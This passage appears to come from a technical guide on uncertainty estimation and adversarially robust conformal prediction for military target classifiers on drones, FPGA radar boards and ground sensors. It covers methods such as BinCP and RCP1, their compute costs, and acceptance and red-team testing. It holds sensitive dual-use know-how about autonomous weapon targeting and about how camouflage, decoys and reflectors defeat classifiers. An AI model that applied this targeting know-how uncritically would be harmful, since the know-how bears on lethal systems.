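A device can only estimate a pass rate or an average score, which it does by classifying many noisy copies of the image. Gendler and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 using the average score, but they did not allow for estimation error, so their guarantee was exact only for an unlimited number of copies. Yan and colleagues showed in 2024 that correcting for this error made the prediction sets contain every label, and they designed a new score to shrink the sets. CAS, also from 2024, used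 the whole distribution of noisy scores to get a tighter bound. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, all three methods assume around 10,000 forward passes per image.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's own method, BinCP, reduces each noisy copy to a yes or no. It has three steps:

1. For each calibration image, find the highest probability that at least 60% of the noisy copies give to the true label. Set a conformal threshold from these values in the usual way.
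2. Lower the 60% to allow for the enemy's change. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the formula gives 40%.
3. For a new image, keep every label that reaches the threshold in at least 40% of the noisy copies.

The engineer calculates the 40% limit once, before deployment, but the device still has to allow for sampling error. With 150 copies, a true pass rate of 40% typically gives an observed rate between 32% and 48%, so the method also keeps labels whose observed rate is somewhat below the limit. Yes-or-no counts have tighter error bounds than averages, which is one reason BinCP needs fewer copies.

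With 2,000 passes, a 90% target and σ = 0.5, BinCP sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.8 of the ten labels at r = 0.25 and 3.5 at r = 0.5, compared with 3.3 and 4.2 for CAS. With fewer passes, CAS sets grew considerably, while BinCP sets were still small with about 150. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that even 150 passes take a lot of computation. A drone with time for one or two extra passes per frame cannot run that many.

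### One noisy pass

RCP1 needs a single pass. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then run ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target:

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ)

For a target coverage of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, adding r/σ = 0.5 gives 1.78, so the engineer calibrates at 0.963. With r = 0.5, the sum is 2.28 and the engineer calibrates at 0.989.

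In the proof, independent noise leaves the images exchangeable, so the sets cover unaltered images at the stricter rate. The smoothing bound then limits how far the enemy can lower the chance of coverage for each image. This chance differs between images, but the engineer can still apply the formula to the average. The bound is a convex function, so uneven rates never give a lower average guarantee than even ones with the same average. For example, if the sets contain the true label for all noisy copies of half the images and for 80% of the copies of the other half, the average is 90%. With r/σ = 0.5, the guaranteed rates are 100% and 63%, which average 82%, compared with 78% when every image starts at 90%.

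The stricter target enlarges the sets and requires more calibration data. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a 90% target and σ = 0.5. The BinCP sizes are the RCP1 sizes plus the published differences between the two methods.

| Radius r | Calibrate at | Fewest calibration images | Labels per set: RCP1, 1 pass | BinCP, 50 passes | BinCP, 150 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.963 | 26 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
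| 0.50 | 0.989 | 88 | 5.3 | about 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.997 | 369 | 10 | 10 | 5.9 |

At r = 0.25, one RCP1 pass gives prediction sets about as small as those from 150 BinCP passes. At r = 0.75, RCP1 returns all ten labels, probably because Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrated on about 205 images and the formula requires at least 369 to give a finite threshold. Even with enough calibration images, the sets could be large.

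Calibrating on the minimum number of images also leaves a large risk for any one device. At r = 0.5 with 88 images, the Beta law described earlier gives a 5% chance that the guaranteed coverage under attack is below about 80%. With 1,000 images, there is a 5% chance that it is below about 87%.

With more classes, the sets can become too large to use. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, RCP1 sets averaged 34 labels at r = 0.25 and 98 at r = 0.5. Only 8% and 4% of the sets, respectively, contained one label or none.

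### Noise that the enemy cannot predict

RCP1's guarantee averages over fresh noise. An enemy who knows the noise in advance can look for a change to the image that works with that noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that coverage can then fail. The device therefore has to draw new noise for every image from a source the enemy cannot predict. Software that starts its random number generator from the same value at every power-up would be unsafe, because a captured drone could reveal the sequence. The generator also has to keep up with the camera, since a 640 × 640 colour image needs 1.2 million random values.

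The noise also makes the output less stable. The same image can produce "tank" on one run and "tank, carrier or truck" on the next. Zargarbashi and colleagues found considerably more variation with RCP1 than with BinCP. Repeating the pass and keeping the shortest set would break the guarantee.

### How much the noise costs

Neither paper compares the classifier's accuracy with and without noise, but the set sizes give some indication of the noise's effect. At a radius of only r = 0.06, BinCP sets on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.5 labels with σ = 0.12 and 2.4 with σ = 0.5. At r = 0.37, however, the sets with σ = 0.12 contained all ten labels, so using little noise does not work for larger radii.

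These networks were also trained on noisy images. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski took a network trained with σ = 0.12 and ran it with σ = 0.5, the sets averaged 8.8 labels even at r = 0.06. RCP1 and BinCP work with any already trained classifier in theory, but a buyer whose frozen network was trained without noise will probably get sets of little use.

A second network can remove the noise before classification. Zargarbashi and colleagues did this for ImageNet with a denoising model of 552 million weights followed by a classifier of 305 million. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, RCP1 took 2 minutes 46 seconds for 5,000 images with one pass per image. BinCP, with 128 passes per image, took about 5 hours 55 minutes, roughly 128 times as long. Networks this large are a poor guide to what an embedded board can run.

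### Missed objects and approved labels

The same correction works for conformal risk control when the loss runs from 0 to 1. The engineer replaces the permitted average loss α with Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on street scenes, where the system marks every pixel that might belong to a chosen class and the loss is the share of that class's pixels it fails to mark. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.06, the correction lowers a 15% limit to 10%. For cars, which filled 5.4% of the average image, the marked area grew from 8.3% to 11.0%. For pedestrians, which filled only 1.6%, it grew from 18.9% to 25.2%. The test used 100 calibration images and a single split of the data.

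For the hypothetical vehicle detector described earlier, with α = 0.1 and 200 calibration images, the measured miss rate could be at most 0.0955. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, that limit drops to 0.033. Even the lowest cut-off listed for that detector has a miss rate of 0.06, and the rate would probably be higher on the noisy images that the engineer would have to use to measure it.

A newer method gives up prediction sets and decides only whether to approve the top label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call it ProxC. It limits the share of inputs whose label the enemy has changed but which the system still approves. It needs calibration images but no labels for them. On ImageNet, with r = 0.14 and a limit of 5%, the results were:

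| Method | Images approved | Passes to check the label | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with full smoothing when it rejects | 72.4% | 779 on average | 829 |

ProxC's advertised single pass covers only the check. Choosing the label by majority vote takes another 50 passes, so the method is still too slow for most frame-by-frame work. Its limit is an average over inputs, whereas full smoothing certifies each approved image separately. Both certify only that the label has not changed, so a classifier that already mislabels a self-propelled gun as a tank can pass the check.

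### Guarantees without random noise

Network verifiers calculate how far a network's scores can move when its input changes by up to r. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use verifiers in conformal prediction, both developed by Jeary and colleagues in 2024. The first calibrates as usual and runs the verifier on every new image. The second runs the verifier on the calibration images and sets the threshold from their worst-case scores, so it needs no extra work on the device.

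The second version would suit an embedded classifier, but verifiers scale badly. Massena and colleagues explain that the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and that verifiers for small and medium networks already rely on loose bounds, which enlarge the prediction sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cite an average set size of about 4.45 labels for Jeary's method on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.02, and report sets less than half that size for BinCP at the same radius.

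Massena and colleagues instead use networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change. A network with a Lipschitz constant L satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

Suppose this limits the change in the nonconformity score to at most 1 per unit of distance. For r = 0.1, the device raises the threshold by 0.1. In the earlier five-class example, the threshold goes from 0.82 to 0.92, and the device keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.08 instead of 0.18. The blurred image still gets "tank or carrier", since its next most likely label has a probability of 0.06. The device makes one ordinary pass, adds no noise and gives the same answer every time.

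The supplier has to design and train the network with this limit in mind. An ordinary network may have a large L, or one that nobody can bound tightly, and the raised threshold would then allow every label into the prediction set. Massena and colleagues designed the method for real-time embedded systems, tested it on datasets up to the size of ImageNet, and report that it adds almost no computation.

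The two research groups disagree about which approach gives smaller sets. Massena and colleagues claim better results than earlier methods. Zargarbashi and colleagues later reported smaller sets for RCP1 at the small radii used in the verifier and Lipschitz papers, and note that RCP1 also handles radii about ten times larger. But they ran RCP1 on a large vision transformer, so the comparison may partly reflect the better classifier. A buyer with a small network needs both methods tested on networks of about that size.

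Lipschitz limits can also be used to audit ordinary prediction sets. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fresh labelled images have true-label scores below the threshold of 0.82, and 860 have scores below 0.72. No change within r = 0.1 can push those 860 over the threshold, so coverage under attack is at least about 86%, less a margin for sampling error. Massena and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that holds for all radii at once. They also found a mistake in the corresponding bounds of Gendler and colleagues and of CAS, which had not used separate data for the audit. The mistake concerns how far the coverage of ordinary sets can fall, so it does not invalidate the robust sets those papers proposed. A buyer who wants small sets can use the audit to get a curve of guaranteed coverage against radius without enlarging the sets.

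### Calibrating on altered images

Another approach needs less computation because the device makes only one ordinary pass. It deliberately alters the calibration images and sets the threshold from the results. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) used the same standard attack for calibration and testing, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 or 16/255. If the enemy uses exactly the assumed attack at the assumed strength, the altered calibration images and the attacked inputs are exchangeable, and the usual guarantee holds.

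The strength of an enemy's attack is normally unknown, so Qian and Xing studied how far it can differ from the assumed strength. With a 90% target, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for a range of strengths around the assumed value, then fell as the attack grew stronger. Calibrating with a stronger attack raised coverage. In theory, this shifts the tolerated range without widening it, but the range did widen in their experiments. Training the network on altered images, in addition to calibrating on them, made the prediction sets substantially smaller on all four photograph and digit benchmarks.

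This method gives no worst-case guarantee. The theory covers small changes and depends on network properties that an engineer would have to estimate, and the tests do not cover an enemy who uses a different kind of attack. However, the method can handle larger changes than the noise methods can. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to a distance of 1.74, more than twice the largest radius in the RCP1 table.

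### Netting, decoys and reflectors

A small pixel distance describes most battlefield deception poorly. Suppose a tank fills 50 × 20 pixels of a colour image, and netting changes each of its 3,000 colour values by 0.2. The distance is √(3,000 × 0.2²), or about 11, which is 44 times the radius of 0.25. Raising σ enough to cover that distance would add noise many times larger than the full range of the pixel values and hide the tank completely.

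Radar reflectors change fewer pixels, but the change can still exceed the radius. If one reflector brightens five pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is 1.1. With σ = 0.5, RCP1 would have to calibrate at 99.98% coverage, which takes at least 4,600 images, nearly as many as all the MSTAR images that Ye and colleagues used to study such reflectors. With several reflectors, it would need more.

Decoys fall outside the promise at any radius, because the altered image must keep the true label of the original.

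The guarantee applies best when an enemy can make small changes to the image data between the sensor and the classifier, for instance through compromised camera software or weak interference. Even then, the buyer should ask what would keep the changes small. An analyst viewing the images might notice a large change, but an autonomous drone may have no one checking its images, and an intruder who can alter pixels freely has no reason to keep the changes within a distance of 0.25.

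BinCP and RCP1 accept any certificate that bounds how much a permitted change can lower the pass rate, so a certificate for patches of a stated size could replace the formula with r/σ. However, the image experiments above limited either the total distance or the change to each pixel value, and none involved a patch or a physical object. A supplier who offers a robust guarantee against camouflage should therefore have to state the permitted changes in physical terms, such as the type and area of netting. The worst-case calibration of Csillag and colleagues suits changes that the buyer can list in advance better than a pixel radius does.

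## Choosing for a drone, a radar and a ground sensor

The methods described so far need between one and 10,000 forward passes per image, so the device rules many of them out before a buyer compares their merits. Six questions, taken in this order, narrow the choice:

1. Which methods fit the time, power and memory that the main network leaves free?
2. Can the supplier still change the network's weights?
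3. What output can the user act on?
4. What guarantee does the task require?
5. How could the enemy adapt?
6. Will true labels come back, and how soon?

The buyer can settle the first question with a timing test on the board and the second by checking the supply contract, both before collecting any field data. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) sorts methods in a similar way, by the changes they require and the guarantees they provide. The questions of whether the enemy adapts and whether labels come back are last because they determine how long a guarantee will hold and whether anyone can renew it.

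The table gives the resource requirements that matter for the first two questions. The storage figures for the Laplace and distance methods assume 512 features and ten classes.

| Method | Change to the weights | Forward passes per image | Storage beyond one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None | 1 | One number |
| Last-layer Laplace | None | 1 | About 1 MB |
| Distance score | None | 1 | About 1.1 MB |
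| Split conformal thresholds | None | 1 | One number, or one per class |
| Adaptive or weighted conformal thresholds | None | 1 | 1 to 8 KB |
| Comparison with recent outputs (TCUQ) | None at run time | 1 | 13 KB on a microcontroller |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, though training with dropout may help | 4 to 128 | None |
| Deep ensemble | Separate training for each member | Commonly 5 | Four more networks |
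| Packed-Ensembles | New training | 1 | Little or none |
| Variational Bayesian network | New training | One per draw of the weights | About one more network |
| Evidential network | New training | 1 | None |
| Lipschitz-bounded network with robust sets | New design and training | 1 | One number |
| Robust sets from one noisy pass (RCP1) | Training on noisy images | 1 | One number |
| Robust sets from many noisy passes (BinCP) | Training on noisy images | About 150 | Two numbers |
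| Earlier robust sets based on smoothing | Training on noisy images | About 10,000 | A few numbers |

Civilian benchmarks match the pass counts. In tests by Lafage and colleagues, a variational network took 16 times as much computation as a single network, Monte Carlo dropout took ten times as much, and a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble each took four times as much. Packed-Ensembles took about the same as a single network. On particle-physics data, *Evidential Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Jet Identification* (2025) reports that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout took ten times as long as evidential networks.

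No published trial appears to have compared all these methods on military hardware, so the recommendations below are judgements based on partial evidence. Each comes with a fact that would reverse it.

### A drone with a fixed detector

The Swedish drone's detector takes about 30 ms per pass, and the drone flies at about 20 metres a second. If the passes run one after another, the delays are:

| Use | Forward passes | Delay | Distance flown |
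|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 | 30 ms | 0.6 m |
| Five-member ensemble | 5 | 150 ms | 3 m |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 10 | 300 ms | 6 m |
| BinCP | 150 | 4.5 s | 90 m |
| Earlier smoothing methods | 10,000 | 300 s | 6 km |

The last delay would use up nearly all of the 320-second Scaleout mission that Tom's Hardware described.

Batching would help only a little if each pass covers the full frame. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) tested batches on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board from the same family as the drone's. Processing about three images at once instead of one raised throughput by 13%. Larger batches gave no further gain because images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels already kept the processor busy. With the same 13% gain, the five-member ensemble would still take 133 ms and 150 passes would take 4 seconds.

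Running the passes on crops saves far more time. A small classifier took 3.2 ms per pass on an Orin Nano. At that speed, five passes take 16 ms per candidate, in which the drone flies 0.3 metres, and 150 passes take about half a second, in which it flies about 10 metres. The detector's 30 ms is additional. Batching may speed up crops more than full frames, since a small crop leaves much of the processor idle, but the engineer would have to measure that.

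The drone can also run its detector less often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign reader on an Orin Nano that runs its network once every few frames and updates a tracker on every frame. If the drone ran its detector every third frame, it would have about 70 ms free in each 100 ms, minus the time the tracker takes. That is enough for two more full passes or about 20 passes on crops. But a vehicle that comes into view just after a detection pass could go unseen for another 100 ms, or two metres of flight.

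The fixed detector rules out evidential training, Lipschitz limits and a new ensemble of detectors. The drone may also have no radio link for referring doubtful images to an analyst, so its flight software needs a rule for every possible prediction set. For example, "tank or carrier" might be enough to keep following a vehicle, while "tank or civilian truck" should make the drone look again or leave the vehicle alone.

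The recommendation is to keep the single pass and calibrate its outputs. Conformal risk control sets the confidence cut-off, separate conformal thresholds set the label lists, and a distance score on the detector's features flags unfamiliar vehicles. The first two add almost no computation, but the distance score requires a detector compiled to output its features. All three steps must run in the time left after detection. A similar step on Dorise and colleagues' satellite board took 2.4 ms.

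The resulting guarantee covers the average share of vehicles missed in conditions like those of the calibration flights. It does not cover new camouflage, and in-flight updates cannot restore it because the drone receives no labels while flying. A munition that destroys itself brings back no images to label, so the practical course is for analysts to label a random sample of images from drones that return, and to load new thresholds before the next flight.

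The second choice is a set of three small crop classifiers, trained on images from different sites or sensors, which check one candidate about every five frames. This set takes more time and must handle many candidates, but its classifiers do not share the detector's features. The buyer should switch to it if the frozen detector gives unlisted vehicles about the same distance scores as listed ones.

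### A radar classifier on an FPGA

A radar classifier often receives a small image chip of one vehicle, so each pass through the network can be very short. Zhang, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Low-latency, Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition on FPGA*, measured the time per pass on a ZCU104, an embedded FPGA board. Two of the four researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their network has only about 30,000 weights. It treats each pixel as a point linked to its four neighbours and discards pixels with a weak radar return, which cuts the computation by 92.8%.

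The network took 0.105 ms per image on average, from receiving the image to producing the label. An external meter showed a power draw of 6.3 W, or 0.66 millijoules per image. Zhang and colleagues also ran four ordinary image networks on the same board, and these took 0.88 to 12.1 ms.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, started from larger radar networks and removed the channels that contributed least relative to the time they took. On the ZCU104, this cut AlexNet's running time from 2.55 to 0.49 ms and that of a newer network with attention layers from 17.38 to 3.33 ms. They chose the board partly because its resources are comparable to those of an FPGA made for space.

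| Network on the ZCU104 | MSTAR accuracy | 1 pass | 5 passes | 150 passes | 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact graph network (Zhang and colleagues) | 99.1% | 0.105 ms | 0.5 ms | 16 ms | 1.1 s |
| AlexNet, cut for speed (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | 91.6% | 0.49 ms | 2.5 ms | 74 ms | 4.9 s |
| Attention network, cut for speed (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | 97.2% | 3.33 ms | 17 ms | 0.5 s | 33 s |
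| Slowest ordinary network (Zhang and colleagues) | 99.3% | 12.1 ms | 61 ms | 1.8 s | 121 s |

Only the single-pass times are published; the rest are multiples of them. If a radar produced 100 chips a second, five compact networks would use about 5% of the available time, while five attention networks would fall behind. Neither study includes the additional time needed to form the radar image and find the vehicles in it. The compact network also takes longer on images with more bright pixels, so the engineer needs to know its time on a cluttered scene as well as its average time.

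The energy figures are less comparable than the times. Wickramasinghe and colleagues give 2.82 millijoules per image for AlexNet at a lower clock speed, which implies about 3 W, but they estimated this with the chipmaker's design software instead of measuring it. Both studies compare the FPGA with desktop or server processors, so neither shows how an embedded GPU would perform. An FPGA can be less efficient than an embedded GPU. For a large building-damage detector, *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* found that an FPGA board drew about 2.4 times as much power as the Jetson and did less computation per watt.

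Even with passes this short, BinCP's added noise could increase its computation about sevenfold, from a seemingly acceptable 16 ms to over 100 ms. The compact network saves computation mainly by dropping pixels below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 8. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would push about half of the empty pixels above that threshold. BinCP's guarantee would still not cover a typical radar reflector.

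Training against small pixel changes has a similar limitation. When an attack could shift every pixel value by up to 8/255, the attention network's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 75.7% before the cuts and from 97.2% to 70.8% after them. The cuts therefore lowered accuracy under attack by about five points but ordinary accuracy by only 0.3, so a test without the attack would miss most of the loss. Ye and colleagues had argued two years earlier that such changes are hardly feasible, because the enemy would have to break into the radar system. Reflectors on the vehicle are a more realistic threat, and *ARMOR* did not test them.

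If the supplier can still train the networks, we recommend an ensemble of five compact networks, with a conformal threshold for each class and an alarm based on mutual information. Five passes take about 0.5 ms and use about 3.3 millijoules. The five sets of weights need 0.6 MB of the board's 4.8 MB of on-chip memory, although the engineer would have to check that the accelerator's buffers leave room for them. An analyst can see from the prediction sets which listed vehicles remain possible, and the alarm marks images on which the networks' predictions conflict. A radar aircraft or satellite can usually send some images down, so analysts can label a random sample and recalibrate when the terrain or the enemy's vehicles change.

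The members should be trained on data from different sites where possible. All the accuracies in the table come from MSTAR, where the ground around a vehicle often indicates its class. Discarding weak pixels may remove some of that ground, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it stops the classifier from relying on the ground.

The second choice is a variational network with five fixed draws of its weights, which takes the same time to run as the ensemble. Its advantage is that Ye and colleagues tested variational networks against simulated reflectors, while nobody appears to have published the same test for an ensemble. The ensemble ranks first because ensembles have usually done better on other kinds of unfamiliar image. The variational network would become the first choice if it detected more altered vehicles than the ensemble at the same false-alarm rate in a side-by-side reflector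 test. If the supplier can't retrain the network, the fallback is a distance score on the existing one.

### A battery-powered ground sensor

The closest thing to an on-device comparison of methods for a microcontroller is a 2025 study by Lamaakal and colleagues, which used civilian images and sounds. Their method, TCUQ, keeps a record of the last 16 images and makes one forward pass per new image. It calculates four numbers: how far the class probabilities have moved from those one, two and four images earlier, how much the features have changed, how often the label has switched, and how uncertain the current prediction is. A small formula, fitted in advance on labelled examples of clean, distorted and unfamiliar inputs, combines these into one uncertainty score.

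They compared TCUQ with the plain classifier, a deep ensemble and an early-exit ensemble on two boards. The small one is the STM32L432KC described earlier. The large one, an STM32F767ZI, has several hundred kilobytes of working memory. The results for CIFAR-10 photographs were:

| | Plain classifier | TCUQ | Early-exit ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large board: time | 58.3 ms | 59.5 ms | 84.0 ms | 96.0 ms |
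| Large board: program size | 344 KB | 356 KB | 541 KB | 578 KB |
| Large board: peak working memory | 78.5 KB | 81 KB | 88 KB | 85 KB |
| Small board: time | 291 ms | 298 ms | Did not fit | Did not fit |
| Small board: program size | 188 KB | 201 KB | Did not fit | Did not fit |
| Wrong label ranked as more uncertain than a right one | 84% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Unfamiliar image ranked as more uncertain | 88% | 93% | 90% | 92% |

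For spoken commands on the small board, TCUQ took 169 ms, just over half the deep ensemble's time. Its detection gains on that task were small. It ranked wrong labels correctly 92% of the time and unfamiliar sounds 91% of the time, compared with 90% on both for the plain classifier. A specialised detector of unfamiliar inputs reached 95% on CIFAR-10 but only 74% on the sounds.

TCUQ detected lasting falls in accuracy better than the deep ensemble. A fall counted when accuracy over the last 100 inputs dropped more than three standard deviations below normal. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TCUQ scored 0.63 on distorted speech and the ensemble 0.57. On the most distorted CIFAR-10 images, TCUQ scored 0.80 and the ensemble 0.70, although another table in the paper gives TCUQ 0.77. A sensor that classifies one image every ten seconds takes about 17 minutes to collect 100 inputs, so the test is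 relevant to snowfall or a dirty lens, but much less so to a single passing column.

Several of the timings conflict. For the same network and task on the large board, the paper lists TCUQ at 59.5 ms in one table and 8.9 ms in another. For spoken commands on the small board, it lists 169 ms and 48 ms. In the table with the shorter times, TCUQ also uses less energy there than the plain classifier, 2.7 millijoules against 3.1, even though it runs the same pass plus extra computation. Lamaakal and colleagues say their deep ensemble used five copies of the network by default, which should take nearly five times as long as one, but the reported times are less than twice as long. TCUQ's design makes it plausible that it adds little to a single pass, but the exact savings over ensembles are not reliable.

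The test data also leave doubt about whether the results apply to a ground sensor. The streams were benchmark items joined end to end, including unrelated photographs from CIFAR-10. A ground sensor watches a single scene, where a change in the output may mean that a vehicle has arrived, and a parked decoy can produce a consistent but wrong label for hours.

TCUQ's "streaming conformal" step guarantees much less than the conformal methods described earlier, because it uses no labels after deployment. It blends the uncertainty score with the network's lack of confidence, tracks the value that 90% of these blended scores fall below, and withholds the answer when a new score exceeds that value. A separate control keeps withheld answers within 15% over the long run. If the tracking works, about 10% of inputs exceed the threshold. This controls how often the sensor withholds an answer but doesn't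 limit how often its answers are wrong.

If new camouflage raises the error rate from 5% to 40%, 40 out of 100 labels are wrong. Once the threshold has risen along with the scores, the sensor withholds about ten answers, so it still reports at least 30 wrong labels. In a month with no errors, it would withhold about ten correct answers out of 100. Lamaakal and colleagues prove no theorem for this step and do not report how closely the share of inputs above the threshold matched its target.

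For the ground sensor, we recommend the plain INT8 classifier with fixed conformal thresholds for each class and a distance score with a fixed alarm threshold. With 64 features and ten classes, the distance score needs about 19 KB, which fits in the 68 KB that the CIFAR-10 classifier leaves free. The sensor can send the label set and the alarm in a few bytes. Because the alarm threshold is fixed, the user can tell from a rise in the alarm rate that conditions have changed, whereas TCUQ's moving threshold would hide much of that rise. True labels may become available only when a crew collects the sensor or a drone inspects the site, so the engineer should plan to recalibrate in batches.

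TCUQ's uncertainty score, used with a fixed threshold, is the runner-up. It needs less storage and could reveal gradual changes that a single image would not. It is the better choice if recordings from the sensor's own site show that it catches more wrong labels than the distance score at the same alarm rate. *SNAP-UQ*, which monitors intermediate layers, is another single-pass candidate, but it needs more memory than this chip's 64 KB. Its working memory peaked at 85 KB on a task where both ensembles ran out of memory.

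## Testing the method on the device and monitoring it in service

The methods recommended for the drone, the radar and the ground sensor all depend on thresholds, and a threshold fits only the system on which the engineer set it. The buyer should therefore test the compiled and quantised network on the production board, with images from the production sensor.

### Testing the compiled network

A supplier may calibrate the original 32-bit network and then deliver the INT8 version. In the earlier example, rounding to INT8 raised the tank probability from 0.844 to 0.883 and lowered the carrier probability from 0.114 to 0.084. If the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10, it shrinks from "tank or carrier" to "tank". An accuracy test would not detect this change because the top label is the same.

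The engineer has to reset the thresholds after any change to the weights, compiler, sensor or image processing. Recompiling the same weights counts as a change, because TensorRT chooses between implementations by timing them on the board, so two builds can round differently. If the project has stored its calibration images as raw sensor frames, the engineer can rerun them through the new version without collecting or labelling more, but a new camera or lens requires new images. The software can store a fingerprint of the network file and processing settings with each threshold, and withhold the prediction sets if the fingerprints no longer match.

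The buyer should withhold the acceptance images from the supplier and collect fresh ones for each retest. A device that falls just short of the requirement still has about a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the supplier submits ten such versions, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. So the contract should limit the number of attempts or make each retest stricter.

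### Latency and power under the worst conditions

The buyer should repeat the long, hot and crowded timing test used to set the budget with the uncertainty step switched on. The battery should be at the lowest charge the mission allows, and the motors and radio should be running because they draw on the same supply. Measuring power at the battery includes the camera and voltage converters, which the board's own power reading may leave out.

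A half-hour flight at 30 frames a second produces 54,000 frames. A requirement that 99% of them finish on time allows 540 late ones, which could all fall within 18 seconds. The contract should therefore also limit how many frames in a row can be late.

Missed deadlines can also lower coverage. Suppose the device runs out of time and skips the uncertainty step in 5% of cases, and the prediction sets it does produce contain the true label 92% of the time. If a missing set counts as a miss, coverage is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is below a 90% requirement.

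### How many labelled cases the test needs

The shortest acceptance test allows no misses. Showing coverage of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence then takes 29 cases, because if coverage were 0.90 or lower, the chance of covering all 29 would be at most 0.90²⁹, or 4.7%. Showing coverage of at least 0.99 takes 299 cases, or 473 if one miss is allowed.

Good devices often fail such short tests. The table gives the chance of passing each of three tests. A device with coverage of 0.90 passes each test at most 5% of the time.

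| Test | True coverage 0.92 | True coverage 0.95 | True coverage 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cases, no misses | 9% | 23% | 75% |
| 180 cases, at most 11 misses | 22% | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1,300 cases, at most 111 misses | 78% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

For an 80% chance of passing, the number of cases is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the required coverage and p₁ is the true coverage. With 0.90 and 0.92, n is about 1,300. The difference between the two is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

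A device calibrated to 90% on average will usually fail a test that requires proof of more than 90%, even if the supplier made no mistake. Because coverage follows a Beta distribution, a single device can also fall below its calibration target by chance. The engineer can calibrate at 95% instead, which cuts the test to about 180 cases but makes the prediction sets larger. The buyer should limit the average set size in the same contract, or the supplier could pass by returning every label for every input.

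### Why video frames are not separate cases

At 30 frames a second, 1,300 frames take only 43 seconds to record. If the prediction set misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, nearly identical one. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases the frames are worth:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between misses within an encounter. If 13 encounters give 100 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,300 frames are equivalent to about 26 independent cases, which is too few even for the shortest test.

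The simplest remedy is to count each encounter once, using a frame chosen at random or the frame on which the system would act. The tester should spread the encounters over many flights and days, as with calibration images. If coverage varies between flights by more than chance would explain, the tester has to calculate the margin of error from the variation between flights.

### Classes, range and weather

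Five vehicle classes, three range bands and three kinds of weather make 45 combinations. Testing each with 29 cases takes 1,305 encounters, but almost every device would fail if no misses were allowed in any combination. Even a device with 99% coverage in every combination would have only about a two in a million chance of passing all 45 tests.

A more practical test spreads about 1,300 encounters evenly across the combinations and reports coverage separately for each class, range band and kind of weather. Each class then has 260 cases. If the tester allows at most 17 misses per class, a class with true coverage of 95% passes about nine times in ten. The buyer can add larger samples for a few combinations chosen in advance, such as tanks at long range in fog. Choosing them after seeing the results would make chance variation look like a weakness.

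Simulated images can help find combinations worth testing. In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) describe such a search at Sandia National Laboratories for a system that detects drones. They measure uncertainty mainly with ensembles, generate more images like the most uncertain ones, retrain the network and measure again. Their early results show that the network is less likely to be right when uncertainty is high, but the paper leaves open how much testing is enough. Images found this way are deliberately difficult, so a tester cannot use their miss rate to estimate coverage in the field.

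Field trials could supply the real encounters. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army has tried its target-recognition software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The article does not mention uncertainty estimates or coverage.

### A test team that adapts

A test team should play an opponent who studies the device, because ordinary trials do not include one. The team should have full knowledge of the network, thresholds and alarms, and a copy of the device to practise on. The buyer sets the team's time, materials and permitted changes to vehicles and movements, based on what an enemy could realistically do.

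The test needs two phases with separate data. In the first, the team tries many tactics and records how the prediction sets change. In the second, it uses its best tactic on new encounters, and only the results from these encounters count. Suppose the team tries 20 tactics on ten vehicles each, and true coverage stays at 90% under all of them. There is still a 77% chance that at least one tactic appears to cut coverage to 70% or less.

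If the sets contain the true label in 60 of 100 new encounters, the tester can say with 95% confidence that coverage against that tactic is no higher than about 68%. The tester should also count how often the device gives a wrong label without raising an alarm. After the supplier recalibrates, the team should get another round of testing.

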